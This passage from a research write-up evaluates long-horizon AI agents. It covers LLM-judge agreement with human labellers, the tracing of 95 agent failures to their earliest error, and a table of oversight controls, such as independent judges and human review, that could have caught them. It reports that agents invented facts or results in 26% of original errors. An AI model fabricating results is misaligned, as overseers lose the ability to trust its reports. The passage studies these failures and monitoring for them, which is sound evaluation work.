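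Judges can be better at naming a broad type of failure than at locating it. On 40 trajectories, HORIZON's judge agreed well with human experts about failure categories (a kappa of 0.84). But when Rahman and colleagues had two judges sort mistakes into the most detailed categories, the judges' agreement was only 0.30. For an on-off test, a sensible compromise is to have people label a random sample of trajectories from each version at each length, without knowing which version produced them, and use those labels to estimate the judge's errors.

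Restarting runs, as Shen and colleagues did, avoids some of the judging. If both versions restart many times from the same confirmed mistake, their success rates show how well each recovers from it, but not which errors each would make on its own.

### Where errors enter and which controls reach them

The *Dependable Long-Horizon* study suggests looking for the source of a failure near the beginning of the run. It traced each of 95 failures back to the earliest error whose effects reached the end. In 71 of them, that error first damaged what the agent knew or believed about its task, such as a plan or a list of facts. Bad decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the original errors, and invented facts or results for 26%.

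Human labellers had separately marked the decisive mistake in 88 of these runs. The study's starting point matched theirs in 40 runs and came earlier in 37, by a median of three steps. The labellers often marked the step where an agent acted on an assumption already in its plan. A log that begins only when something visibly goes wrong would miss these cases.

For each failure, Claude also judged which controls could have observed the error and reached the part of the system it affected:

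| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| Goals and limits fixed before the task starts | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule that stops stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The study is inconsistent about this, because checkpoints reach only one run in its list of controls.

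Nobody reran the agents with these controls in place. The runs also came mostly from question-answering tasks, where software tests have less to check than in a repository. An independent judge might cover the most failures and still be a poor choice if it often interrupted runs that were going well. A developer could check for this by running the judge on successful runs too, first in a mode that flags steps without stopping the agent.
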